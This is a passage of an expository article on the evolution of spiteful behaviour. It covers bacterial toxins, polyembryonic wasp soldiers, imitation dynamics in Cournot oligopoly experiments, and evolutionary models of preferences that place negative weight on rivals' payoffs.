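Both methods of accounting give this optimum. Under the older method, a parent in a fully mixed population of 20 loses about 0.053 at the optimum, and an equal benefit is counted under relatedness, so the large territory can look like spite. Patel and colleagues attribute that benefit to the parent's own young, who face less competition for land. The parent's total gain is positive until the population reaches the optimum, where it is exactly zero under full dispersal. The neighbours are also never less related to the parent than individuals in other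 groups are, so spite cannot arise in the model.

The choice of accounting changes what a biologist must show to claim a case of spite. The actor must lose over its lifetime, even after competition eases, and its victims must be less related to it than those who benefit. Male fig wasps show why the second requirement matters. Their fights over females are sometimes fatal and intensify sharply as the number of males in the fig falls. Klaus Reinhold's 2003 model treats fights with non-relatives as a net loss to the fighter, which would make them spiteful if males can recognise their brothers. Gardner noted in 2004 that nobody had tested whether they can. If they cannot, Patel and colleagues would class the fighting as extreme selfishness.

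### Toxins in bacteria

Nearly all bacteria produce bacteriocins, toxins that mostly kill members of their own species. Making them takes energy, and in species such as *Escherichia coli* a cell has to burst to release them. Other cells of the same strain survive because the toxin gene is linked to a gene for immunity. The toxin therefore spares kin without the cell having to recognise them, and selection can favour this harm to competitors without any intent to harm evolving.

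With West and Angus Buckling, Gardner modelled how much toxin a strain should make. Let r be the proportion of a group that belongs to the producer's clone, and s the share of competition that takes place within the group. A fraction sr of the producer's competitors are then clonemates, with a relatedness of 1. Since relatedness to one's competitors must average zero, relatedness to the rest is:

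R = −sr / (1 − sr)

When the clone makes up half the group, R is −1 if all competition is local, about −0.33 if half of it is, and zero if none is. In the model, strains make more toxin as competition becomes more local. Toxin production peaks at intermediate values of r, because a very rare clone cannot make enough toxin to affect its competitors, and a clone that fills the group has no competitors there to kill.

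In *Spite and virulence in the bacterium Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Inglis, Gardner and colleagues (2009) tested these predictions by looking for the social conditions that favour toxin production in this bacterium, which can infect people. The team found that toxin producers had a large advantage over a sensitive strain unless they started out very rare, in which case they killed too few competitors to offset the disadvantage of making the toxin. The team also examined how toxin production affects the severity of infections in wax moth larvae.

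That work did not separate the scale of competition from the mixture of strains. *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) varied each independently. The researchers first checked that making the toxin slowed growth. When each strain grew alone, the sensitive strain outgrew the producer but not a mutant of the producer that lacked the toxin. When the producer and the sensitive strain were grown together in equal numbers, the producer won by a wide margin.

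In the main experiment, the researchers divided each population among several tubes and let the bacteria grow for ten hours. In some populations, half the tubes held only producers and the other half held only sensitive cells. In others, every tube held an equal mixture of the two. To make competition global, the researchers pooled all the tubes before drawing cells for the next round, so tubes with more growth contributed more cells. To make it local, they sampled each tube separately, so being in a productive tube gave no advantage. They repeated the cycle for five transfers and ran the experiment six times.

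Toxin producers did better in mixed tubes than in single-strain tubes (F = 43.16, P < 0.0001) and better under local than under global competition (F = 6.08, P < 0.015). In single-strain tubes, the sensitive strain took over every population under global competition, because the toxin slowed the producers' growth and never reached sensitive cells. Neither strain gained significantly in single-strain tubes under local competition. In mixed tubes, producers had the advantage under both local and global competition.

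The evidence is thus much stronger for an effect of the mixture than for an effect of the scale of competition. The effect of scale even tended to be larger in the single-strain tubes, although not significantly (P = 0.14). Those tubes contained no other strain to harm, so local competition helped producers there only by shielding them from faster-growing bacteria elsewhere.

The scale of competition had a weak effect partly because Inglis and colleagues began with 50% producers, a proportion at which their model predicts little effect. If making the toxin reduces growth by 1% and exposure to it reduces a victim's growth by 10%, their approximation gives producers a relative fitness of 1.0225 under local competition and 1.02 under global competition. When producers make up only 1% of the population, their relative fitness is about 1.045 under local competition and 0.991 under global, so the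 toxin spreads only if competition is local. Once producers exceed 10%, they can also spread under global competition, because enough of those who benefit from a victim's death carry the gene.

An experiment on helping strengthens the case for local competition. In 2004 Ashleigh Griffin, West and Buckling used almost the same design to study siderophores, molecules that *P. aeruginosa* releases to gather iron and that neighbouring cells can share. Making siderophores uses a cell's own resources. Global competition and single-strain tubes favoured production, while local competition and mixed tubes selected against it, as Gardner and West's argument predicts.

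In nature the two factors are harder to separate, because dispersal changes both. Bacteria that travel further meet more unrelated bacteria, which favours toxin production, but they also compete more widely, which disfavours it. Inglis and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment with *Xenorhabdus*, bacteria that live with nematode worms, in which toxin production was greater under high dispersal. The supply of victims apparently mattered more in that experiment than the scale of competition. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review, reports that where parasites made bacteriocins, mixed infections killed fewer hosts than single-strain infections did, presumably because the strains were killing each other.

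Whether this behaviour counts as spite depends partly on whether the actor is the strain or the individual cell. The experiments measured the growth of strains, and a toxin-producing strain gains when it wins, so for the strain the behaviour is selfish. It is also cooperative towards the cell's clonemates, as *The territorial nature of aggression in biofilms* notes. Only the individual cell makes a sacrifice, and the loss is certain if it bursts, because it then leaves no further offspring. But Inglis and colleagues say it is unclear whether a cell has to burst to release soluble toxins such as the one in the 2011 experiment. A cell that survives might make up its loss as its competitors die, and applying Patel and colleagues' test would require measuring whether it does.

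### Soldier larvae that kill their brothers

Sterile animals avoid this difficulty because their behavior cannot increase their own number of offspring. Females of the parasitic wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* commonly lay one male and one female egg in a moth egg. Each wasp egg divides into a clone of 1,000 to 2,000 embryos, which develop inside the growing caterpillar. Most become larvae that can mature into adults, but some become soldiers, which die without reproducing. Soldiers bite competitors, and female soldiers kill many of their brothers.

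A male wasp develops from an unfertilised egg and inherits genes only from his mother. If the parents are unrelated, a gene in a female has a one in four chance of also being in her brother, whereas her clone sisters carry all her genes. Brothers and sisters compete for the same caterpillar, so a female soldier's brothers are less related to her than her average competitor is. Gardner therefore interprets female soldiers' killing of their brothers as spite. He adds that a gene in a male has a one in two chance of being in his sister, so males have less to gain from killing sisters. Females also disperse after mating to find new hosts, so their competition is less local than the males'.

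If this explanation is right, soldiers should attack less related embryos more often. An experiment by Giron and colleagues (2004) supported this prediction, but Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, found the reverse. They mated females with males from either the same strain or a different one, and left the females' identical sisters unmated to lay male eggs. The resulting male and female broods varied in how closely they were related to each other. In 244 trials, they placed a soldier with a mass of embryos of the opposite sex for an hour and recorded whether it bit them. Female soldiers attacked more often than male soldiers, as expected, but soldiers of both sexes attacked the more closely related embryos more often (p < 0.001).

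Dunn and colleagues offer two explanations, both speculative. Low relatedness within a brood may be a sign that mates are scarce, which would make siblings of the opposite sex more valuable alive. Alternatively, the preference may be a by-product of the way soldiers recognise other species. The experiment had to use soldiers that emerge late in development, which mainly fight other species, while the small early soldiers mainly attack their own. Spite among early soldiers therefore remains possible, but it lacks what would have been the most direct evidence for it.

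Otsuki, Uka and colleagues (2019) offer a rival account in *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male*. They argue that brothers and sisters are not in conflict, because the killing also benefits the dead males' genes. On this view, killing a male resembles the programmed death of a cell in a body. Adults mate as they emerge from the dead caterpillar, so a male clone does best when there are many females and just enough males to mate with them. If 2,000 adults emerge, every male survives, and each can mate with L females, the best number of males is 2,000/(L + 1), rounded up. This gives 96 males when L is 20 and 40 when L is 50. Broods reared in the laboratory produced 40 to 120 males per 2,000 adults, which corresponds to about 94–98% of the males dying.

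Otsuki and colleagues assumed the range of L instead of measuring it, which weakens the evidence from the close fit. Their explanation also requires that males almost never mate after leaving the caterpillar. Grbić, Ode and Strand, who discovered the killing in American wasps, thought such matings were possible, so they interpreted the killing as a conflict between the sexes. The embryos' behaviour is also inconclusive. Male embryos often hide in the caterpillar's fat, which suggests a conflict, but Otsuki and colleagues reply that a few males have to survive for the brood to mate.

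The soldiers' sterility may also be unrelated to their brothers. *Sexual complementarity between host humoral toxicity and soldier caste in a polyembryonic wasp* (Uka, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2016) reports that female soldiers become more numerous when other parasites invade the caterpillar. *Male soldiers are functional in the Japanese strain of a polyembryonic wasp* suggests that soldiers may first have evolved to fight such invaders. A larva that gives up reproduction to defend its clonemates is an altruist, and it would lose little more by also killing its brothers.

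### Other disputed cases

Few other candidates indisputably meet both of Patel and colleagues' requirements. In many bees, wasps and ants, workers eat eggs laid by other workers, which leaves more food for the queen's sons. E. O. Wilson proposed in 1975 that harm could evolve by directly helping a close relative of the actor, even if the victim was not negatively related to the actor. Gardner counts the eaten eggs as negatively related too, because a worker is less related to her nephews than to the average male in the colony. Workers that lay few eggs of their own have little to lose, but their egg-eating can be interpreted as either helping a brother or harming a nephew.

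Red fire ants are a possible example of spite, because workers that carry a gene variant called b kill queens that lack it. Biologists call such a gene a greenbeard, because it makes its carriers recognisable and changes how they treat others. A spiteful greenbeard has trouble spreading at first in a large population, since carriers' relatedness to non-carriers is close to zero while the gene is rare. Gardner points out that only a few queens compete in one place, so chance can make the gene common among them even when it is rare everywhere else.

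Some behaviour that looks like spite is better classed as selfishness once biologists identify the right actor. A male cowpea beetle transfers more sperm than the female can store, and the surplus appears to flush out sperm from earlier males. The surplus sperm fertilise nothing, but *Sperm Sociality* treats this as selfishness by the male, who gains from it.

In house mice, a gene variant called the t haplotype benefits from damaging rival sperm when a female mates with one male, but not when she mates with several. Males with one copy of the variant pass it to about 90% of their offspring instead of the usual half, because it damages sperm that carry the normal version. *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice* describes this as a selfish benefit in competition among one male's sperm. However, the variant impairs all of the male's sperm to some extent, and when they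 competed with another male's sperm under controlled conditions, they had an 87% probability of failing to fertilise the eggs. The t haplotype might be called spiteful when females mate with several males, because it then lowers its own transmission as well as its victims'. In the wild population that the researchers studied, it died out in less than a decade.

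## Copying whoever does best

Toxin producers spread because their competitors died, but a strategy can also spread while everyone survives if people or firms copy whoever does best. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its rival lose 3 finishes ahead, so a rival that copies the higher scorer will adopt the harmful strategy.

Some people are more inclined than others to copy whoever does best. The University of Groningen's *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behaviour* (2015) describes an experiment that sorted participants by whether they looked at what most others chose or at how much money others earned. A month later, participants returned and played in groups with others who learned the same way. Those who looked at earnings behaved more selfishly. However, the researcher did not assign the learning styles, so the people who looked at earnings may already have been more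 selfish.

### Why competitive output lasts

The standard model of copying comes from the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo, who published it in 1997. An earlier version, Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, considers a fixed number of identical firms that sell the same product. In each round:

1. Every firm chooses an output, and total output determines the price.
2. Every firm sees what the others produced and earned.
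3. In the next round, each firm adopts the output that earned the most.
4. Occasionally a firm experiments with some other output.

In the long run, all firms produce the competitive (Walrasian) output, which is the output a firm would choose if it took the price as given. As firms experiment less often, the share of time in which they all produce this output approaches 100%.

A four-firm market in *The separation of economic versus EA parameters in EA-learning* (Alkemade, La Poutré and Amman, 2004) shows why. The margin on each unit is 200 minus total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 40 units and earns 1,600. At the competitive output, each firm makes 50 units and the margin is zero, so none of them earns anything.

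All the firms face the same margin, so if one makes x units and another makes y, the difference between their profits is:

(x − y) × margin

The larger producer therefore earns more when the margin is positive and loses more when it is negative. The table shows what happens when three firms keep the same output and the fourth tries different levels.

| Three firms make | The fourth tries | Margin | The fourth earns | Each other firm earns | Do the others copy it? |
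|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 30 | 1,500 | 1,200 | Yes |
| 40 | 35 | 45 | 1,575 | 1,800 | No |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 225 | 250 | No |
| 50 | 55 | −5 | −275 | −250 | No |
| 60 | 50 | −30 | −1,500 | −1,800 | Yes |

Without experiments, the firms would stay at any output they all shared, because none would see a more profitable one. One firm trying 50 units is enough to move all four from any other shared output to the competitive one, but moving them away from 50 takes at least two experiments in the same round. For example, if one firm cuts its output from 50 to 30 while another raises its to 60, the margin is 10 and the firm producing 60 earns the most. The others copy it, and all four lose money until one tries something closer to 50. If each firm experiments once in a thousand rounds, two experiments in the same round are hundreds of times rarer than one.

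The firms don't have to intend harm or even know that their output affects the price. The theorem doesn't specify how long the process takes, and it could take very long if firms rarely experiment. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result to other games, including contests for a prize and the use of a shared resource. In a shared fishery, a crew that overfishes can earn more than the others while leaving less for everyone, and the other crews may then copy it.

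The proof depends on the firms having identical costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) show in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that with even the slightest difference in costs, the firms will spend some of the time at every output they could have in common. A low-cost firm can earn the most even when its output is a poor choice, and its rivals copy the output without getting the lower cost. Suppose all four firms make 50 units, but one has a unit cost 1 lower than the others. If it cuts its output to 49, it earns 98 while the others earn 50 each, so they copy the cut.

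### The same algorithm with and without copying

Vega Redondo's firms learn only by copying and experimenting, so his theorem doesn't establish whether firms learning from their own experience would reach the same output. *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning* (Vriend, 2000) compares the two kinds of learning by applying two variants of a genetic algorithm to the same kind of market. A genetic algorithm keeps a pool of candidate rules, here output levels. It copies the more successful rules more often, combines parts of different rules and occasionally changes rules at random.

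*Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning* (Vallee and Yildizoglu, 2007) describes the social and individual variants of the learning algorithm. In social learning, all firms share one pool of rules, one per firm, so a successful rule can pass from one firm to another. In individual learning, the algorithm runs separately on each firm's own pool, so a firm can only build on its own rules. Vriend's firms reached the competitive output under social learning and the Nash output under individual learning.

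In the four-firm market, the same experiment can succeed in one variant and fail in the other. If one firm raises its output from 40 to 50, it earns 1,500 and its rivals earn 1,200 each. In the standard genetic algorithm, a rule's chance of being copied is proportional to its profit. In the shared pool, the new rule's chance is 1,500/5,100, or about 29%, compared with 24% for each of the others. In the firm's own pool, the new rule's 1,500 is compared with the 1,600 that the firm earned by making 40, so the algorithm favours the old rule. The other firms' losses do not affect this comparison.

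Vriend's experiment is the clearest evidence that copying between rivals can produce the effect when the same kind of learning without copying does not. But in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, Arifovic and Maschek (2006) questioned Vriend's cost assumptions and the way his algorithm worked. They also pointed to earlier work by Jasmina Arifovic in which learning led to competitive output with or without copying.

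Vallee and Yildizoglu trace much of the disagreement to how a firm evaluates output levels it has not just used. One method calculates what each level would have earned at the last round's price. If all four firms make 40, the margin is 40, and each additional unit appears to add 40 to profit. The firm ignores the fall in price that its own expansion would cause, so it keeps expanding until the margin disappears. In their simulations, prices quickly reached the competitive level. Firms can reach competitive output without copying anyone, by mistakenly treating the price as fixed. Vriend's contrast holds when firms judge each output level by the profit it actually brought.

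### How many rules share a pool

Sharing a pool of rules doesn't always lead to competitive output either. Alkemade and colleagues varied the pool's size from 4 to 200 rules while keeping four firms in each market. With 100 rules, all 20 runs converged to the Nash output of 40. With 4 rules, the results depended on technical settings, such as the number of binary digits used to represent an output. Under one setting, the average output was close to 50, but results varied between runs, and in some the firms ended up producing so much that they lost money.

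Alkemade and colleagues attribute the erratic results to a lack of variety, because four rules can become nearly identical before the algorithm has found a good one. The dilution rule suggests a second reason why the size of the pool matters. A firm that expands harms only the three rivals in its own market, but the algorithm compares its rule with every other rule in the pool. If M rules play in random groups of four, the output that maximises relative payoff when all the others also use it is:

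200 / (5 − 3/(M − 1))

This gives an output of 50 for a pool of 4, about 44 for a pool of 8 and 40.2 for a pool of 100. The last figure is almost equal to the Nash output.

One of their other tests does not fit this explanation. When firms could copy only their direct opponents, the pool of 100 still moved towards the Nash output, although pairwise comparison should favour 50 in a pool of any size. That test used seven-digit rules and a mutation rate of 0.1 per digit, ten times the usual rate, so about half the rules changed at random in every generation. Vega Redondo assumed that such experiments are rare.

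### Memory and copying from other markets

A firm that remembers its past profits can recognise some bad experiments. If it raises its output from 40 to 50, it earns more than its rivals but less than the 1,600 that each firm earned the round before. If firms copy the most profitable output they remember, all four return to 40. Alós-Ferrer (2001) proves in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory* that with at least one round of memory, the long-run outcomes include every output from the Nash level to the competitive one.

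Memory helps keep a market at the Nash output if it starts there, but it doesn't help firms leave the competitive output of 50 each. A firm that cuts its output from 50 to 45 earns 225 instead of nothing, but its rivals earn 250 by staying at 50. That is now the highest profit anyone remembers, so the firm goes back to 50. Firms also return to their starting output at levels between the Nash and competitive outputs. If all four firms make 45, each earns 900. A firm that tries 50 earns 750, less than it remembers earning at 45, and one that tries 40 earns 1,000 while its rivals earn 1,125 at 45.

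Copying from other markets has a similar effect. Suppose there are several separate four-firm markets in which every firm produces 40, and firms copy only their counterparts in other markets. A firm that expands to 50 earns 1,500, while its counterparts still earn 1,600, so they have no reason to copy it and it has a reason to return to 40. Its expansion harms its three rivals, but this gives it no advantage because firms no longer compare themselves with rivals in their own market.

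### What people do when they see rivals' profits

Economists have tested these predictions by paying people to run imaginary firms. In 1999 Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler reported an experiment that varied what participants knew in four-firm markets. Markets were more competitive when participants had more information about their rivals' outputs and profits, and less competitive when they had more information about demand and costs, which would have helped them work out their own best output.

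In a 2002 experiment with three-firm markets, Theo Offerman, Jan Potters and Joep Sonnemans varied the feedback participants received after each round. Participants who saw only total output tended towards the Nash outcome. When they could also see how much each rival produced, they were more likely to restrict output together, which raises everyone's profit. Also showing them each rival's profit gave them someone to copy and made competitive outcomes more common, although some groups still colluded.

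In 2007 Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler tested whether it matters whom people can observe. Some participants saw the outputs and profits of their direct rivals, some saw those of people in the same position in other markets, and some saw both. Markets were more competitive when participants saw only their direct rivals than when they saw only people in other markets. Participants were also more likely to copy someone more successful when the gap in profits was larger.

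Apesteguia and colleagues proved that competitive output should lose its special status when costs differ. Yet in their 2010 experiments, it remained a good predictor of market outcomes even when participants had different costs. People may not follow the model's exact rule, or the experiments may have been too short for the long-run result to matter.

The number of players also matters. Arifovic, Diao and Hanaki (2024), in *An individual evolutionary learning model meets Cournot*, predicted how feedback would affect new groups and found the predicted effect in games with three and four players, but not with two. With two firms, each player can already work out the other's output from the total, which may explain why additional feedback changed little.

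People may also stop copying over time. In a Cournot experiment by Friedman, Huck and colleagues, models fitted to individual choices suggest that participants switched from imitating the most profitable rival to behaviour that made collusion easier. They punished rivals and later forgave them, though they may not have meant to encourage cooperation. A short experiment could therefore overstate how long competitive output lasts among people, who can abandon a copying rule, unlike the firms in Vega Redondo's model.

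### When a clever rival cannot exploit an imitator

Copying the best can leave everyone with nothing, but in many two-player games an imitator can fall only a limited distance behind a cleverer opponent. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011), in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, refer to a companion paper in which they identify the games where no other decision rule can exploit a player who imitates whenever the opponent did better. They describe exploitation as a "money pump", in which the opponent keeps taking more from the imitator without limit.

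In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can keep beating an imitator every round. If the imitator plays rock, the opponent plays paper and wins. The imitator then copies paper, so the opponent plays scissors, and so on. In a game with finitely many actions, an opponent can win indefinitely only if some of the actions form a cycle in which each one beats the one before.

A game can contain this kind of cycle even if it also has an action that never loses. Duersch and colleagues give an example in which a fourth action beats rock, paper and scissors, but an imitator will never discover it if the opponent plays only the other three.

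The earlier two-firm market has no cycle, because the firm whose output x gives the higher value of 90x − x² always finishes ahead, by the difference between the two values. If an imitator starts at 30, a rival can move to 35 and finish 125 ahead. Once the imitator copies 35, the rival needs an output with a higher value to get ahead again. It can gain another 100 by moving to 45, where the value peaks. After the imitator copies 45, the rival can never beat it. The rival's total lead can't exceed 225, whatever outputs it chooses and however long they play.

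The imitator is safe only in relative terms, since both firms then earn nothing.

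## When selection favours caring about others' losses

Firms that copy the most profitable output can ruin one another without wanting to. A firm might also expand because its managers want to finish ahead of a rival, and selection would then act on that motive through the profits it brings. Economists use the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992, to study how motives evolve. In these models, individuals inherit or learn a preference instead of a fixed action, and each takes the action that best satisfies that preference given what the others do. The actions determine everyone's material payoffs, such as food or money, and preferences that bring higher payoffs become more common.

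A preference for a rival's losses can survive such a process even though its holder gives up payoff to satisfy it, because the preference can also change what the rival does.

### A known preference as a commitment

In the earlier two-firm market, the margin is 90 minus total output, and two selfish firms make 30 units each. Suppose firm A instead maximises its own profit minus firm B's. A then makes 45 units whatever B does. If B is selfish and knows this, it does best by making (90 − 45)/2 = 22.5 units, which leaves a margin of 22.5.

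| Firm A | Firm B | A makes | B makes | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 30 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| Maximises relative profit | Selfish, knows A's preference | 45 | 22.5 | 1,012.5 | 506.25 |
| Maximises relative profit | Selfish, thinks A is selfish | 45 | 30 | 675 | 450 |
| Maximises relative profit | Maximises relative profit | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |

A earns 112.5 more than it would if it were selfish, because B cuts its output. If B doesn't know about A's preference and keeps making 30 units, A earns 225 less than a selfish firm would.

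If A were selfish, it could announce that it would make 45 units, but B would have no reason to believe it. If B cut its output to 22.5, A would earn the most by making 33.75, so B would expect A to make less than it announced. A firm that cares about its lead is not tempted to do this. Its preference works as a commitment, because it binds the firm to a course of action and so changes how others respond. Thomas Schelling discussed the value of such commitments in 1960, and Robert Frank later argued that emotions can serve the same purpose.

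In a large population where firms meet at random and recognise each other's preferences, the advantage of maximising relative profit shrinks as more firms do it. These firms earn 1,012.5 against selfish firms but nothing against each other. If all other firms are selfish, the two types earn the same average profit when 2 in every 11 firms maximise relative profit. *Interdependent Preference Formation* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997) finds a similar mixture in the hawk–dove game. Players who care enough about relative payoff always fight. Selfish opponents give way to them, but they also fight each other, so neither type can take over.

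Preferences milder than firm A's do less damage. Suppose each firm maximises its own profit plus α times its rival's, so that α is 0 for a selfish firm and −1 for firm A. Alex Possajennikov proved in 2000 that, in a class of games that includes this market, exactly one value of α is evolutionarily stable, and in this market it is −1/3. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton describe a result of this kind in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*.

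Two firms with this weight each make 33.75 units and earn about 759. They would each earn 900 if both were selfish, but a firm that became selfish on its own would earn only 729, because its rival would expand to 36 units.

When everyone places the same negative weight on others' payoffs, everyone's payoff usually falls, as it does here. Milchtaich (2012) proves in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* that in symmetric games, gradually increasing the weight everyone places on others' payoffs never lowers those payoffs if the equilibrium is stable. An equilibrium is stable, roughly, if players who drift slightly away from it have an incentive to return. At some unstable equilibria, more altruism makes everyone worse off.

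### Outdoing the rival and outdoing selfishness

When the firms choose output, firm A earns more than B and more than it would have earned by being selfish. When firms choose prices instead, a preference can put a firm ahead of its rival but leave it with less than it would have earned by being selfish. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells 90 units minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Selfish firms charge 60 and earn 3,600 each. A firm that maximises relative profit charges 45, and a selfish rival that knows this cuts its own price to 56.25. The first firm then earns about 3,291, which is more than the rival's 3,164 but less than the 3,600 it would have earned by being selfish.

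Mild altruism has the opposite effect. If a firm adds a third of its rival's profit to its own when it chooses a price, it charges about 65.5, and the selfish rival raises its price to about 61.4. The altruist earns about 3,615, more than the 3,600 each firm earns when both are selfish, but its rival earns about 3,765. A process that keeps the higher earner in each pair would therefore favour the firm that maximises relative profit. If selection instead compares each firm with a large population of selfish pairs, the altruist does better than either of the other types.

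*The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997; published 2000) compares selfish players with others in the same game who care about both their own payoff and its ratio to the average. Everyone knows who has which preference. The paper proves that players who care about relative payoff earn more than selfish ones in two broad classes of games, unless both types choose the same action.

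One class is games with strategic complements, where a higher action by one player makes a higher action more attractive to the other, as with prices. In a two-player game of this kind, the selfish player cannot finish ahead. If it did, the other player could improve both its own payoff and its standing by copying the selfish player's action. The other class is games with strategic substitutes, where a higher action by one player makes a higher action less attractive to the other, as with outputs. For these games, the proof also requires that a player's action affects the others in a consistent direction, and that the game has no asymmetric equilibrium when everyone is selfish. With several players of each type, the theorems for both classes add a condition that ties higher payoffs to higher or lower actions.

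A version of the hawk–dove game shows why the condition on asymmetric equilibria matters. Two doves get 10 each, two hawks get 1 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 15 and the dove gets 5. If the selfish player fights, the other player can give way and get 10 less than the selfish player, or fight and leave both with 1. A player with only a moderate concern for relative payoff will give way and end up with less than the selfish player. Hehenkamp shows in *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games* that the advantage also exists in some games outside the two classes.

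The indirect approach also differs from Schaffer's test for finite populations, in which the residents keep playing as before when a harmful mutant appears. In the indirect approach, the residents respond to the mutant, and their response can remove the mutant's advantage. In one game with three actions, at every equilibrium at least one player could switch actions and hurt the other more than itself. Yet when one player cares about relative payoff and the other is selfish, the only equilibrium gives the selfish player a payoff of 3 and the other player 2.

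In *Interdependent Preference Formation*, Koçkesen and colleagues compare selfish people with people who care about relative payoff when both play the same game, using shared resources, such as fisheries, and public goods as examples. People who care about relative payoff take more from the fishery and contribute less to the public good, and others partly make up for it. Whatever the mix of the two types, those who care about relative payoff end up with more than the selfish do. If everyone interacts with everyone else, richer parents have more surviving children, and the total population has an upper limit, then eventually only people who care about relative payoff remain.

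Parents who chose their children's preferences might decide differently. A child who cares about relative payoff will do better than selfish neighbours, but could end up with less than if it had been selfish too, because its preference changes how everyone behaves. Koçkesen and colleagues find that in some of these games, parents who foresee this would still teach their children to care about relative payoff.

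Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that in almost every game with continuously variable actions, and for almost every family of departures from selfishness, some degree of departure earns a player a higher payoff than selfishness would in the same position, provided the other player is selfish and can see the departure. This is because a small change from the best action lowers the player's payoff very little. If a firm in the output market has a weight of −0.1 and its rival keeps making 30 units, the firm makes 31.5 and loses 2.25 in profit. If the rival sees the preference, it cuts back to about 29, and the firm gains about 27.

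The theorem doesn't establish whether the advantageous departure will be spite, altruism or overconfidence. A little altruism is usually harmful in games that reward a little spite. The proof also doesn't cover games with only a few possible actions, because a slight change in preference may not change what anyone does in them.

A companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), gives a rule for which way preferences depart from maximizing one's own payoff in games with a single equilibrium. When the departure is a weight on the other player's payoff, and under the paper's further conditions, the rule predicts spite if actions are strategic substitutes and altruism if they are complements. This matches the two markets, where the stable weight is −1/3 when firms choose outputs and +1/3 when they choose prices.

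### When rivals cannot see the preference

Rivals won't back down because of a preference they cannot observe, so in a large population such a preference only lowers its holder's own payoff. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, showed in 2001 that selection then leads back to selfish preferences, or at least to the way selfish players would behave in equilibrium. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya reached a similar conclusion in 2007.

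Selection can favour caring about rivals' losses even if rivals only sometimes recognise the preference, especially when it is mild. Suppose selfish rivals recognise a firm's preference in some meetings and otherwise assume it is selfish, and the firm knows which. A rare firm that maximises relative profit earns more than 900 on average only if rivals recognise it in over two thirds of meetings. A firm that puts a weight of −0.1 on its rival's profit needs recognition in only about 8% of them.

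Heifetz and colleagues also studied players who observe each other's preferences with some error. They could not extend their general theorem to this case, because such games often have many equilibria. In an example with a single equilibrium, overconfidence or underconfidence survived as long as the size of the error was bounded. Friedman and Singh (2009) find that a taste for vengeance can also be viable in large groups whose members observe it imperfectly.

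A harder problem is that a selfish firm can pretend to maximise relative profit. If its rival believes it, the rival makes 22.5 units. The pretender can then make 33.75 and earn about 1,139, more than a sincere firm's 1,012.5. If this becomes common, rivals have less reason to limit their output in response to any firm, sincere or not. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players know each other's preferences, but acknowledge that players often have an incentive to mislead others about them.

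Repeated contact is the usual defence of the assumption. A rival doesn't have to know why a firm makes 45 units if it sees the firm do so every round. Suppose A always makes 45 units, while B makes 30 in the first round and then chooses its best response to A's last output. A earns 675 in the first round and 1,012.5 in every round after that. A firm can gain from its preference even if rivals observe only its behaviour, but a selfish firm that patiently acts the same way can gain just as much.

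### Competition within a group

A hidden preference can still spread if selection compares the individuals who interact. Firm A finishes ahead of B even if B doesn't know about A's preference and doesn't respond to it, so a market that keeps the more profitable of the two will keep A.

When the N members of a group compete only among themselves for places, an individual maximises its relative payoff by placing a weight of −1/(N − 1) on each other member's payoff. That weight is −1/4 in a group of five but only −0.01 in a group of 101, so local selection on payoffs alone would do little to favour a strong dislike of others' success in a group that large.

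Ok and Vega-Redondo's case for selfishness assumes that the population forms many groups and that selection compares individuals across all of them. In 2020 Ingela Alger, Jörgen Weibull and Laurent Lehmann examined which preferences evolve when only some individuals move between groups. They found that local competition can favour a negative weight on the payoffs of others in the group. Limited migration also makes group members more closely related, which raises that weight. The preference that evolves therefore depends on both the scale of competition and relatedness, as selection on bacterial toxins does.

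### What others' success reveals

People might also have evolved to compare themselves with others for reasons unrelated to harm. Larry Samuelson proposed in 2004 that people may have evolved to care about relative consumption because this makes up for incomplete information about their environment.

For example, someone who catches five fish a day may not know whether the lake has few fish or they are fishing in the wrong place. If their neighbours catch ten, there is probably a better place worth looking for. A person who is dissatisfied with having less than their neighbours will search more when searching is likely to succeed, without having to work out why.

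Under this explanation, people have no reason to sink a neighbour's boat, and doing so would remove a useful source of information. The explanation suggests that people should care most about others in similar circumstances, and care less when they already know what they themselves could achieve. Harm that evolved through competition should instead target individuals who compete for the same places, even if people learn nothing new from those individuals' success.

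A dislike of having less than others is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured harming them. But the explanation doesn't rule out a motive to harm. If evolution produced a general discomfort at being behind, rather than a response to useful information, a person could relieve it either by catching more fish or by reducing the neighbour's catch. Selection would favour removing the second response if it usually did the person more harm than good, but that is a separate question from why the discomfort evolved.

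### A motive or a flexible strategy

The indirect approach assumes that individuals act on preferences, so its results cannot show that evolution had to produce preferences. In the output market, a firm that always makes 45 units out of habit would earn as much as firm A if its rival knew about the habit. DiGiovanni and colleagues add such fixed actions to the earlier models and find that caring about others' payoffs is no longer the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

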